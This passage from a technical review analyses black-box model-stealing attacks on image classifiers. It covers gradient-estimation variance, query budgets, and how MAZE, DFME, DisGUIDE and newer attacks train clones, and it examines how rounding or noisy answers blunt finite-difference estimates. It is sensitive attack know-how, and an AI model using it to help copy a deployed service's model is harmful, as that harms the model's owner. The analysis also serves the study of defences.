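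Averaging random directions makes sense only when their number, $m$, is far below $d$. An attacker who can make $d$ queries for an image should instead measure $d$ perpendicular directions, and the individual pixels are the simplest choice.

### One trade-off, two complaints

Zhao and colleagues object that pixel-level estimation takes very many queries and has high variance. An attack cannot have both problems in full when the variance comes from random sampling. If the victim returns exact answers, an attacker who measures every pixel gets the same gradient every time. The finite step causes a small error, but that error is also the same each time. Sampling variance arises only when the attacker saves queries by leaving some directions out.

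If the attacker measures $m$ randomly chosen pixels, multiplies their rates by $d/m$ and sets the rest to zero, the variance is $(d/m-1)\lVert g\rVert^2$, the same as for $m$ tilted directions. In *Zeroth order optimization with orthogonal random directions*, Kozak, Molinari and colleagues (2021) treat random pixels and random perpendicular directions as members of one family, which runs from a single direction to the full finite-difference gradient. DFME uses a single direction, which takes two queries and gives an error of 55 gradient lengths. Measuring every pixel takes 3,073 queries and leaves no sampling error. Measuring half as many directions, 1,536, gives an error of one gradient length.

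The method that Zhao and colleagues describe takes one small step for every pixel, so it is among those that need the most queries. Any variance they see must come from something other than random directions, such as errors in the query answers or a true gradient that varies greatly from pixel to pixel.

Farzin, Pun and colleagues wanted an estimator without any variance, so they replaced random directions with a fixed set. The directions are spaced evenly enough around a sphere that averaging certain simple functions over them gives the same result as averaging over the whole sphere. The smallest set that works for gradients has $d+1$ directions. They query the model both forwards and backwards along each direction, which takes 6,146 queries for a 32×32 colour image, two more than central differences on every pixel. Central differences are a special case of their method. A more elaborate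 set would reduce the error from the function's curvature, but it needs at least $d(d+3)/2$ directions, or 4.7 million for this image.

### Whether the dependence on $d$ can go away

Much recent theory studies how to minimise a function that can only be evaluated, rather than how to measure its gradient at one point. Random directions are better suited to minimisation, because the errors of successive steps can cancel. However, Berahas and colleagues point out that a method using one random direction per step needs steps about $d$ times smaller, and hence about $d$ times as many of them. Each step takes two queries instead of $d+1$, so the total number of queries is of the same order. Ye and Chang (2025), in *Can a One-Point Feedback Zeroth-order Algorithm Achieve Linear Dimension Dependent Sample Complexity?*, describe query growth in proportion to $d$ as the best possible for methods that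 compare two answers. They achieve the same growth when each query returns only a single noisy value.

The number of queries can grow faster with $d$ when the answers are noisy. *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) proves that it grows as $d^2$ for a class of bowl-shaped functions. Very smooth functions need fewer queries to reach high accuracy, but the number still grows as $d^2$.

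Farzin, Braun and Shames (2026) show in *From Cursed to Competitive* that, for suitable functions, the average path of a random-direction method approaches the minimum as fast as ordinary gradient descent, whatever the number of inputs $d$. But it only gets within a certain distance of the minimum, and that distance depends on $d$ and on the variance of the estimates. To get closer, the user has to average more directions at every step, so the number of queries can still depend on $d$ even though the number of steps does not.

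Removing the error from the finite step does not reduce the variance either. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) combines differences at randomly chosen step sizes so that their average is exactly the gradient. The best versions use two to four function values per direction, and the bound on their variance still contains the term $(d-1)\lVert g\rVert^2$. A version that uses a single value can have infinite variance.

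To do better, one needs to know something about the gradient in advance. Ryabchenko, Qian and Mou (2026) study such knowledge in *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization*. They start from a guess $r$ at the gradient, subtract the change that $r$ predicts from the measured change, estimate only the remainder from random directions and add $r$ back. The estimate is still right on average, but its variance now depends on the error of the guess. For directions on the sphere and a small step, it is

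$$\frac{(d-1)\,\lVert g-r\rVert^2}{m}.$$

In model stealing, the clone's input gradient is an obvious guess for the victim's. If it were within 10% of the victim's, the variance would be 100 times smaller. But with one direction and 3,072 input values, the error would still be 5.5 gradient lengths, compared with 0.1 for the guess alone. The correction improves on the guess only when the number of directions $m$ exceeds $d-1$, and by then it would be better to measure every pixel. Ryabchenko and colleagues consider long optimisation runs, where random errors average out over many steps but a constant error in the guess would not. In that setting, their method's dependence on $d$ ranges from the usual level with useless guesses to almost none with perfect ones.

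Knowing a small subspace that contains the gradient helps more. *Parameter-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization with Ellipsoidal Sampling* (2026) restricts the random directions to such a subspace, so the variance depends on the subspace's dimension $r$ instead of $d$. If the gradient of a 32×32 colour image were a combination of 100 known patterns, an estimate from one random combination of them would have a variance of $99\lVert g\rVert^2$ instead of $3{,}071\lVert g\rVert^2$, and 101 queries would measure the gradient exactly. No number of queries along those patterns would reveal any part of the gradient outside their span.

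Hübotter and colleagues estimate parameter gradients to train networks without the usual backward computation. They choose their directions from the activity that each input produces in the network's layers, and their estimates align better with the true gradient than those from purely random directions. An attacker can't use the victim's internal activity because the service returns only the final output.

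## How accurate the gradient has to be

The variance of a gradient estimate is a problem only if a noisy estimate is of little use. Data-free extraction is a good test of this because its first attacks used extremely noisy estimates to guide a generator. DFME measures the slope along a single random direction. For a 32×32 colour image, this gives an error of about 55 times the gradient's length, yet DFME's clones came close to the victim's accuracy.

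### The training loop

Two groups developed the approach at about the same time: Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, and Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, the paper that introduced DFME. Both attacks repeat the same round until the query budget runs out:

1. The generator turns random numbers into a batch of pictures. The attacker queries the victim with each picture and with slightly shifted copies, and estimates how the disagreement between victim and clone changes with the picture.
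2. The attacker passes this estimate back through the generator and adjusts the generator's weights so that its pictures cause more disagreement.
3. The generator makes five new batches. The attacker queries the victim once for each picture and trains the clone to match the answers.

MAZE also retrains the clone on stored answers from earlier rounds, which requires no new queries. This keeps the clone from forgetting them and raised its accuracy by 7.3% on average.

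The attacker wants the gradient for the generator's weights, but first estimates the gradient for the picture and then converts it using the chain rule. The conversion needs no further queries and adds no error of its own. The attacker could instead estimate the weight gradient directly, by shifting all the weights slightly in a random direction and generating the pictures again. However, the variance of a random-direction estimate grows with the number of unknowns, and the generator has millions of weights, while a 32×32 colour picture has only 3,072 values.

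Estimating the gradient with respect to the pictures, rather than the generator's weights, also gets more information from the same queries. Suppose the attacker tests ten directions on a batch of 128 pictures. Shifting the weights gives ten slopes, each averaged over the batch, while shifting the pictures gives 1,280, because each picture can have its own ten directions. The errors in these slopes partly cancel when the attacker combines them into one update.

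Both attacks apply the shifts just before the generator's last step, which maps every pixel to the allowed range. Shifting the finished image could produce values the victim model does not accept.

### What a round costs

With batches of $B$ pictures, $N_G$ generator updates and $N_C$ clone updates in each round, and $m$ random directions, a round takes

$$B\,\big(N_G(m+1)+N_C\big)$$

queries. Kariyappa and colleagues used $B$ = 128, one generator update, five clone updates and ten directions, which makes 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048. Eleven of every 16 queries therefore go into the gradient estimate. Their usual budget was 30 million queries, and the table shows how many rounds that would buy with other ways of measuring the gradient:

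| Gradient measurement | Queries per round | Rounds from 30 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| One random direction | 896 | 33,482 |
| Ten random directions (MAZE) | 2,048 | 14,648 |
| Every value of a 32×32 colour image | 393,984 | 76 |
| Every value of a 224×224 colour image | 19,268,352 | 1 |

In 76 rounds, the clone would train on about 49,000 labelled pictures, compared with 9.4 million in MAZE.

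MAZE's clone reached 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 92.3%. When Kariyappa and colleagues queried the victim with random noise instead of generated images, the clone had 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. The generator evidently learned something useful from gradient estimates whose typical error was 17.5 times the length of the gradient itself.

### Results with a single direction

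Truong and colleagues went further and used one direction per estimate. Their clone reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries and 89.9% with 30 million, compared with the victim's 95.5%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, two million queries were enough for 95.2%, one point below the victim.

They also measured how many queries the clone needed to reach 85% on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of directions. The last two columns of the table follow from their batches of 256 pictures and five clone updates per round:

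| Directions | Queries to reach 85% | Rounds | Share of queries that train the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.04 million | 5,600 | 71% |
| 3 | 10.02 million | 4,350 | 56% |
| 5 | 16.33 million | 5,800 | 45% |
| 8 | 13.80 million | 3,850 | 36% |
| 10 | 20.00 million | 4,880 | 31% |

Using ten directions instead of one reduces the error of each estimate from 55 times the gradient's length to 17.5 times. This saved only about 13% of the rounds, and each round took more than twice as many queries.

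These figures are rough. Eight directions did better than five, so chance probably plays a part. Truong and colleagues also lowered the clone's learning rate for the last time halfway through training, or 10 million queries into a budget of 20 million. The two fastest runs both passed 85% just after that point, so their near-tie may be due more to the schedule than to the gradients. Still, nothing in the table suggests that a more accurate estimate makes up for the extra queries it needs.

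Another experiment by Truong and colleagues shows that the estimate's small component along the gradient matters. An estimate made from one direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, but this component is always positive. They reversed the sign of each estimate with a probability of one half, which kept the estimates' lengths and the kinds of directions they lay along but made their average zero. The clone's accuracy never rose above 20%.

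A generator can therefore learn from estimates that are individually very inaccurate, provided that they are right on average. Random error in the directions meets this condition, but a defence that consistently shifted the estimates the wrong way would violate it.

The choice of loss mattered more than the number of directions. DFME's loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the victim's and the clone's raw class scores. When Truong and colleagues replaced it with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1% to 76.7%. The gradient of the KL divergence shrinks as the clone approaches the victim, which leaves the generator with little gradient to learn from. The service returns only probabilities, so the attacker recovers approximate raw scores by taking logarithms and subtracting their mean.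 Without the subtraction, accuracy was 73.2%.

### How much an exact gradient adds

Kariyappa and colleagues ran MAZE again with the victim's true gradients, which they could compute because they owned the victim. They reduced the query budgets to 1.25–20 million, depending on the dataset, to make any difference easier to see. At these budgets, using estimated gradients instead of true ones lowered the clone's accuracy by 3.8% on average. At the full budget of 30 million, the difference was negligible.

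MEGEX's exact gradients add only 4.2 points to the 88.1% that Truong and colleagues obtained with DFME from a victim of the same accuracy. This gain is close to MAZE's average, although estimation looks much worse in Miura and colleagues' comparison of MEGEX with DFME. MEGEX's lead was widest early on, so exact gradients mainly save queries and have less effect on the accuracy the clone can eventually reach.

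The two original groups disagree about using only one direction. Kariyappa and colleagues, who invented MAZE, tested 1, 5, 10 and 20 directions at reduced budgets. On CIFAR-10, using fewer than ten made the clone worse. On traffic signs, five worked best. On SVHN and on small grey pictures of clothing, fewer directions gave better clones, since more of the queries went into training them. Truong and colleagues give a stronger account of the CIFAR-10 result, saying that MAZE's inventors reported the attack could not learn with so few directions.

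The two attacks also differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. MAZE uses the KL divergence and a plain optimiser, whose steps grow with the length of the gradient estimate. A one-direction estimate is typically 55 times too long. DFME uses Adam, which rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients, so an overlong estimate does less harm.

Neither MAZE nor DFME has been easy to reproduce. Truong and colleagues' best attempt at MAZE reached 45.6% on CIFAR-10, about half of the published accuracy, and they write that its inventors declined to share the code. Nguyen and colleagues ran DFME with 30 million queries and got 59.1%, compared with the 89.9% originally reported. This may be because they did not scale the victim's training images to the generator's output range, arguing that an attacker would rarely know the right range.

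A 30-point gap between two runs of the same attack is far larger than any effect of gradient accuracy in these experiments. Truong and colleagues also warn that the result can be sensitive to the attack's settings, and that their query budgets exclude the queries used to tune them. An attacker without real test images would struggle to do that tuning.

### Why the errors average out, and what that costs

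Consider the simpler problem of lowering a fixed, smooth function $f$ by taking steps of size $\eta$ against an estimated gradient. If $L$ is the fastest rate at which the slope can change, one step leads to a value of at most

$$f(x-\eta\hat g)\;\le\; f(x)-\eta\,g\cdot\hat g+\tfrac{1}{2}L\eta^2\lVert\hat g\rVert^2.$$

The middle term is the progress. Because the estimate is right on average, this term averages $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$, just as with an exact gradient. The sideways errors have no effect on it. They do affect the last term, a penalty for overshooting, because the squared length of a one-direction estimate averages $d\,\lVert g\rVert^2$. The guaranteed average drop is therefore

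$$\eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{2}L\eta d\Big).$$

This is largest at $\eta = 1/(Ld)$, where it equals $\lVert g\rVert^2/(2Ld)$. With an exact gradient, the factor of $d$ disappears from both expressions, so the noisy method needs smaller steps, and more of them, as Berahas and colleagues describe.

The same bound gives the total number of queries. With $m$ independent directions, the factor $d$ becomes $1+(d-1)/m$, and each step takes $m+1$ queries. Their product is the number of queries needed for the progress that one step with the exact gradient guarantees. For a 32×32 colour image, this is 6,144 with one direction, 3,389 with ten and 3,203 with a hundred. Measuring every pixel takes 3,073, so sampling directions saves no queries here and takes at most twice as many. An attacker can use queries to make each estimate more accurate or to take more steps.

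*Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011; later published in a journal with Vladimir Spokoiny) shows that, for bowl-shaped functions, methods that follow one random direction at a time usually need at most $n$ times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods, where $n$ is the number of inputs. The proof depends on a bound like the one above. For Gaussian directions, the average squared length of the estimate is at most $(n+4)\lVert g\rVert^2$, so the noise shrinks with the gradient as the method approaches the minimum. The guarantee is weaker for functions with sharp corners, where using finite differences can raise the factor from $n$ to $n^2$.

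*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) shows that, in general, no method can avoid needing many queries. The result covers functions that the user sees only through random samples, much as an attacker sees a new batch of pictures in every round. With two function values per step, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes a number of steps proportional to $d/\epsilon^2$, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With $m$ values per step, the error after $k$ steps shrinks as $\sqrt{d/(mk)}$. This rate depends only on the total number of queries, $mk$, so using the same queries for fewer, more accurate steps does not reduce the error.

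On CIFAR-10, a factor of $d$ would mean 3,072 times as many steps, but DFME needed only about eight times as many queries as MEGEX, which has exact gradients, to reach the same accuracy. This is probably partly because the generator combines the estimates from a whole batch. If all 256 pictures in a DFME batch called for the same change to the generator's weights, their errors would average out like those of 256 directions, and the error would fall from 55 gradient lengths to about 3.5. Real batches are more varied, so the gain must be smaller. The generator's task is also easier than finding a minimum, since it only has to produce pictures on which the clone is still wrong.

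An attacker who stores gradients as training targets is in a different position. Suppose the clone minimises the squared distance between its own input gradient, $\nabla\hat f$, and the estimate. The average of that distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g-\nabla\hat f\rVert^2=\lVert g-\nabla\hat f\rVert^2+\frac{(d-1)\lVert g\rVert^2}{m}.$$

The last term is the variance, which the clone cannot change, so with enough images the noise would cancel here too and the clone would learn the right gradients. But Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker with few real images. The clone is then trained repeatedly on the same few noisy targets, and a large network can memorise the noise. DFME's success with one direction does not show that such an attacker could succeed with equally poor estimates.

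### Larger images

Most of these experiments used 32×32 images. At 224×224, an estimate from one direction has an error of 388 gradient lengths, and Zhao and colleagues argue that data-free attacks become impractical at that size. They ran five of them ten times each against classifiers of 200 bird species and 67 kinds of indoor scene, first without real images and then with 10,000 related ones. In the table, the figure for birds comes first:

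| Attack | Queries without real images (millions) | Failed runs out of 10 | Queries with 10,000 real images (millions) | Failed runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSDB3KD | 5.2 / 5.8 | 3 / 4 | 1.2 / 1.1 | 2 / 2 |
| DFMS | 5.0 / 4.8 | 2 / 2 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1 / 0 |
| EDFBA | 1.6 / 1.8 | 2 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0 / 0 |
| Dual Student | 4.3 / 4.3 | 3 / 2 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 1 / 1 |
| DFME | 4.1 / 4.7 | 2 / 2 | 1.5 / 1.3 | 1 / 1 |

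Of the 100 runs without real images, 23 failed, meaning that the model collapsed during training. Such collapse is a known weakness of generators that learn by competing with another network. Clones from attacks without real images had accuracies between 49% and 56%.

Zhao and colleagues write that the number of queries for images of this size "could reach tens of millions", but their own highest figure is 5.8 million. Restarting after failed runs does not quite account for the difference. An attack that takes 5.8 million queries and fails four times in ten would use about 9.6 million for each success, assuming that failed runs use as many queries as successful ones.

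The table also gives little support to the idea that these attacks need so many queries because of gradient estimation. Dual Student and DFMS never estimate the victim's gradient, yet they needed about as many queries as DFME and failed about as often. The difficulty all three share is training a generator to make useful large images from scratch.

Real images cut the queries needed by all five attacks by a factor of 2.8 to 5.2 and raised their accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Kariyappa and colleagues had seen a similar effect with far fewer images. Given 100 examples from the victim's training data, a modified MAZE needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries. On this evidence, a few real images would help an attacker more than a perfect gradient.

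### Attacks that stopped estimating the gradient

MAZE and DFME are now mainly of historical interest. Their finite differences need soft labels, whereas nine of the 15 data-free attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues list work with hard labels alone. DFME can technically run on hard labels, since its loss also contains the clone's output, which still changes smoothly. But the estimate then mostly reflects the clone's own gradient, which the attacker could compute exactly without queries.

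Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, replaced the victim with a second clone when training the generator. The attacker trains two clones on the victim's answers, and the generator looks for pictures on which they disagree. If the clones are $S_1$ and $S_2$ and the victim is $T$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert S_1(x)-S_2(x)\rVert\;\le\;\lVert S_1(x)-T(x)\rVert+\lVert S_2(x)-T(x)\rVert.$$

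If two clones give different outputs for the same image, at least one of them doesn't match the victim and can learn from that image. The attacker owns both clones, so they can compute the gradient of the disagreement exactly.

In the two-pixel example, the victim has the weights (2, −1), one clone has (0.5, 1), and a second clone has (1, 1). At the picture (0.8, 0.6), the two clones' outputs differ by 0.071, and the gradient of this difference is (0.060, −0.038). The gradient of the difference between the victim and the first clone is (0.295, −0.393). The two gradients point only about 21 degrees apart, and computing the first took no queries to the victim. This close match is partly luck, because two clones can be wrong in the same way. Their outputs then agree, and training does not push the generator towards the pictures that would correct them.

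In tests on CIFAR-10, Beetham and colleagues found that the second clone's gradients were closer to the true ones than DFME's estimates were. DFME's single-direction estimates are far off, so the clone's gradients could be closer and still be inaccurate. The method uses five queries where DFME uses seven. With soft labels, its accuracy was 91.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.1% for DFME, and 45.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.5%. With hard labels, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.7%, compared with 68.4%. Some of the gain may come from averaging the two clones' outputs, which tends to improve accuracy regardless of the training images.

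*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same idea. It trains two clones on identical pictures from different starting weights, adds a term that rewards the generator for covering all the classes, and reuses old answers as MAZE does. It needed up to 65% fewer queries than the best earlier attack to reach the same accuracy. Rosenthal and colleagues were concerned about the cost of the older methods, and put the price of 20 million queries at up to $100,000. At Google Cloud's September 2025 prices, the same number in one month would cost about $22,500, which is still a lot for a copy of a ten-class classifier.

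That earlier attack was DFMS, from *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022). Its generator is trained to imitate a set of unrelated pictures, such as photographs from other classes or computer-drawn shapes on a plain background. Because it needs these pictures, DFMS is not strictly data-free, although the drawn shapes require no photographs. The generator's training uses the clone's predictions to keep the classes balanced and does not use the victim. Beetham and colleagues got 79.6% from DFMS on CIFAR-10 with hard labels, and 85.1% after continuing the training with their own method.

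Removing the gradient estimate did not make the training stable. When Nguyen and colleagues ran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, the clone's accuracy was 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. Their own attack, MetaDFME, is designed to keep the generated pictures from changing so quickly. In each round it copies the generator, trains the copy for two steps to produce pictures on which the clones disagree, and uses the copy for that round's queries. It then updates the original generator only part of the way towards the copy. With ten million hard-label queries, MetaDFME reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and DisGUIDE reached 81.8%. MetaDFME had passed about 75% by two million queries.

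*CaBaGe* (2024) uses several generators, chooses which of their pictures to send, and works out the number of classes during the attack. On limited budgets, it outperformed DisGUIDE on all seven datasets tested. A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), describes DFHL-RS, an attack that produces pictures near the victim's decision boundaries and reuses them to save queries.

Some recent attacks don't train a generator. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker writes prompts for Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, sends each picture to the victim once and trains the clone on the hard labels. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) also uses Stable Diffusion but searches its internal space of image descriptions for pictures that make the victim uncertain. The paper reports 52.1% agreement with an SVHN victim after 2,000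 hard-label queries, compared with 35.6% for DFME.

The comparison with DFME needs caution because Thesia and Suthar also report 85.2% agreement for DFME on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 hard-label queries, whereas Miura and colleagues measured 33.6% accuracy after a million soft-label queries. Agreement and accuracy are different measures, but a gap this large is hard to explain. The advantage of starting with a trained image generator is more plausible than the exact figures, since its first images are already recognisable, while a new generator produces noise.

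## Why small errors in the answers spoil the estimate

DFME's estimates were inaccurate because each one covered only a single direction, and training averaged much of that error away. The victim's answers were as precise as its computer could make them. A real service may return slightly wrong answers because it rounds them, adds noise or computes with limited precision. These errors are too small for a customer to notice, but a finite difference magnifies them.

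### Dividing by a small step

Suppose every answer is wrong by at most $e$. A forward difference subtracts one answer from another, so the two errors can add up to $2e$, and dividing by the step $h$ gives an error of up to $2e/h$ in the slope. Halving the step doubles this limit, but a larger step increases the error from the curvature of the output, which is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}Lh$ if $L$ is the fastest rate at which the slope can change. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, call the first the measurement error and the second the truncation error.

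The two-pixel classifier shows both. Suppose the service rounds its probabilities to three decimals, so that $e$ = 0.0005. At the picture (0.8, 0.6), the true rate for the first pixel is 0.393:

| Step | Slope from exact answers | Slope from rounded answers | Largest possible rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.380 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.391 | 0.400 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.393 | 0 | 1 |
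| 0.00001 | 0.393 | 0 | 100 |

With a step of 0.001, the probability rises from 0.73106 to 0.73145, and the service returns 0.731 both times. The error could be much larger for a slightly different picture. If the probability were 0.731498, a step of 0.00001 would raise it to 0.731502. The service would return 0.731 and then 0.732, and the attacker would compute a slope of 100.

Only the difference between the errors in the two answers affects the estimate. If both answers are too high by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes the error. Hikima and Takeda (2025) contrast two kinds of random error in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*. A smaller step improves the estimate when the same disturbance affects both answers, but worsens it when each answer has its own disturbance.

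### The best step and the error it leaves

An attacker who measures all $d$ pixels can make an error of $\tfrac{1}{2}Lh + 2e/h$ in each. The length of a list of $d$ equal errors is $\sqrt d$ times one of them, which gives a bound that Berahas and colleagues prove:

$$\lVert \hat g-g\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt d\,L\,h}{2}+\frac{2\sqrt d\,e}{h}.$$

The theorem holds whether the errors are fixed, random or chosen by an adversary, as long as none exceeds $e$. It therefore covers rounding, which *Accelerated Zeroth-order Method for Non-Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization Problem with Infinite Variance* (2023) also treats as a fixed error of limited size.

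As the step grows, the curvature term rises and the term with $e$ falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal:

$$h=2\sqrt{e/L}, \qquad \lVert \hat g-g\rVert\;\le\;2\sqrt{d\,L\,e}.$$

This is the error floor, the smallest error that the theorem guarantees with any step. In the two-pixel classifier, $L$ is about 0.48. With answers given to three decimals, the best step is 0.064 and the floor is 0.044, a tenth of the gradient's length, so the attacker can still estimate the gradient quite well.

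The floor grows with the square root of the number of pixels. The next table gives the floor for a gradient of length 1, using $L$ = 0.5 as a round number close to the toy value. A real network's curvature could be very different, so the figures are only illustrative.

| Answers | Best step | Floor, 32×32 colour image | Floor, 224×224 colour image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decimals | 0.2 | 5.5 | 39 |
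| Three decimals | 0.063 | 1.8 | 12 |
| Six decimals | 0.002 | 0.055 | 0.39 |
| Single precision, just above 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.014 | 0.095 |

When the answers are given to three decimals, the possible error is larger than the gradient for both image sizes, so guessing zero for every pixel would have a smaller worst-case error. To guarantee an error below a fraction $\theta$ of the gradient's length, Berahas and colleagues require a gradient at least $2\sqrt{dLe}/\theta$ long. The actual error may be smaller than the worst case, but an attacker cannot tell from the answers alone. Keeping the minimum gradient length the same for a 224×224 image as for a 32×32 one would require answers 49 times more precise.

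Central differences lower the floor because they cancel part of the curvature error, which allows longer steps. Berahas and colleagues' bound gives a floor of about $1.04\sqrt d\,(Me^2)^{1/3}$, where $M$ is an upper limit on how fast the curvature changes. In the toy case, the floor falls from 0.044 to 0.010, but central differences need nearly twice as many queries for a large image. Averaging random directions weakens the guarantee. With forward differences along random directions on the sphere, the gradient has to be $2\sqrt d$ times longer than with pixel-by-pixel measurement for the guarantee to hold, or 111 times longer for a 32×32 colour image.

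Choosing the best step requires knowing $L$, which the attacker usually doesn't. To avoid estimating it separately, Shi and colleagues combine three answers at different distances from the starting point so that the slope cancels and only curvature and noise remain. If the result is no larger than the noise could produce, they lengthen the step, and if it is much larger, they shorten it. This takes extra queries and requires knowing the size of the errors. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) describes a similar method that sets a separate step for each input from the noise level and an estimate of the curvature.

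Methods other than finite differences are probably sensitive to small errors too. *Information-Theoretic Upper Bounds for Deterministic Noise in Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2023) studies how large a fixed error can be before no method can reliably find the minimum of a bowl-shaped function within a given number of queries. For functions with limited slopes, the main term of this limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of input values. Going from a 32×32 to a 224×224 colour image would reduce that term about sevenfold. A classifier is not bowl-shaped, and finding a minimum is a different task from measuring a gradient, so this is only indirect evidence about model stealing.

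### Random noise and the price of averaging

If the errors are random and average to zero, an attacker can reduce them with more queries. Suppose that each answer has independent noise with variance $s^2$. The difference between two answers then has a noise variance of $2s^2$, and dividing by $h$ makes it $2s^2/h^2$. The random-direction estimator multiplies each slope by $d/m$ and adds up $m$ of them, which gives an extra squared error of

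$$\frac{d^2}{m^2}\times m\times\frac{2s^2}{h^2}=\frac{2d^2s^2}{m\,h^2}.$$

This adds to the variance from leaving directions out. Reusing one answer at the starting image for every direction doesn't change the total. Hikima and Takeda find the same dependence on $d$, $m$ and $h$ for central differences, with a smaller constant.

When the attacker measures every pixel, $m=d$ and the extra squared error is $2ds^2/h^2$. For a 32×32 colour image with a gradient of length 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and a step of 0.01 add an error of 7.8. Halving this error by averaging takes four times as many queries. Reducing it to 0.5 would mean repeating every query about 246 times, or 755,000 queries for one image. For a 224×224 image, the same target takes about 1.8 billion queries, more than the attacker would need for exact gradients at 10,000 such images if the answers had no noise.

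A longer step would reduce these numbers but add curvature error. If the attacker chooses the best step each time, halving the total error takes 16 times as many queries with forward differences and 8 times as many with central differences. The noise has to fall by more than half because the attacker must also shorten the step to reduce the curvature error.

Repeating a query helps only if the service adds fresh noise each time. A service that rounds its answers returns the same wrong number every time. Even with fresh noise, Hikima and Takeda recommend using extra queries for new random directions instead of repeats, because new directions reduce the sampling error as well as the error from noise.

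Hikima and Takeda also conclude that random directions beat measuring one input at a time, the opposite of what Berahas and colleagues found. The two groups make different assumptions: Berahas and colleagues allow errors that all push the estimate the wrong way, which averaging cannot remove, whereas Hikima and Takeda assume errors that cancel on average. With enough random directions, the sampling error becomes negligible too, and the remaining curvature error has a bound that does not grow with $d$. The user can therefore take longer steps, which magnify the noise less. In Hikima and Takeda's bounds, the number of queries needed to estimate one gradient to a fixed accuracy grows as $d^2$ with random directions and as $d^3$ with single inputs, or $d^{2.5}$ if the function is smoother. Going from a 32×32 to a 224×224 colour image multiplies $d^2$ by 2,401 and $d^3$ by 117,649.

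The number of queries needed for a full gradient grows in proportion to $d$ when the answers are exact. Noise makes it grow faster, so large images need disproportionately many queries, whichever directions the attacker chooses.

### Numbers and images with limited precision

Some error is present even when the service does nothing to its answers. Computers often store a network's outputs in single precision, where neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about $6.0\times10^{-8}$ apart. Suppose that a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image. Each entry is then about 0.0026 in size, and moving one pixel by 0.00001 changes the output by

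$$0.0026\times0.00001\approx 2.6\times10^{-8}.$$

This is less than half the gap between neighbouring numbers. The stored output either stays the same or jumps by a whole gap, so the estimated slope is 0 or about 0.006 in size, and never close to 0.0026.

Zhao and colleagues use a step of this size, 0.00001, and warn that too small a step causes problems with numerical precision. For pixel-by-pixel measurement on large images, 0.00001 is probably too small. Shi and colleagues describe the customary step for functions with only rounding error as the square root of the machine precision. In single precision that is about 0.00035, which is 35 times larger. Under the assumptions of the floor table, the error can reach 2.3 gradient lengths with a step of 0.00001, but only about 0.1 with a step of 0.0005. The attacker can fix much of this problem by using a larger step. Moving many pixels together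 also helps, because it changes the output more.

Rounding in the network's calculations adds to the error. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) explains that with numbers of limited precision, $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. Different graphics processors add the same terms in different orders, so the same model can return slightly different outputs for the same image, and occasionally a different class. If a service divides its traffic among several kinds of processor, the two answers in a finite difference may contain different errors.

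Rounding to three decimals is a much larger disturbance, and with tiny steps it usually hides the change in output completely. In the example above, a pixel step changes the output by at most $2.6\times10^{-8}$, so the rounded answer changes only if the original probability is that close to a rounding threshold. This would happen for about one image in 19,000. For all the others, the attacker gets an estimate of zero for every pixel. The error is then exactly one gradient length, far below the theoretical maximum of about 39,000 gradient lengths for this step, but the estimate contains no information.

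The image format can also erase small steps. An ordinary 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Zhao and colleagues used a step of 0.00001, which is almost 400 times smaller. That step disappears when the attacker saves the file, and the service receives the original image again. They also applied their method to a model on Microsoft's Custom Vision service, using the same settings as in their other experiments. If the service received 8-bit files, the steps in those queries would have been lost before reaching the classifier.

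An attacker can instead use a step of 1/255. The average pixel in the large-image example then changes the output by about 0.00001, which single precision can easily represent but rounding to three decimals usually hides. The curvature error is larger, at up to 0.38 gradient lengths if $L$ = 0.5. Even the faintest random pattern that changes every pixel, moving each value of a 224×224 colour image up or down by 1/255, has a total step length of 1.5. The output may not stay close to linear over a step that long.

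### Hard labels as the extreme case

A hard label is the most extreme form of rounding. In the two-pixel classifier, it rounds the probability of "cat" to 0 or 1, an error of up to 0.5. The formula for the best step then gives about 2, twice the full brightness range of a pixel. The floor on the error bound is 1.4, three times the gradient's length, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful.

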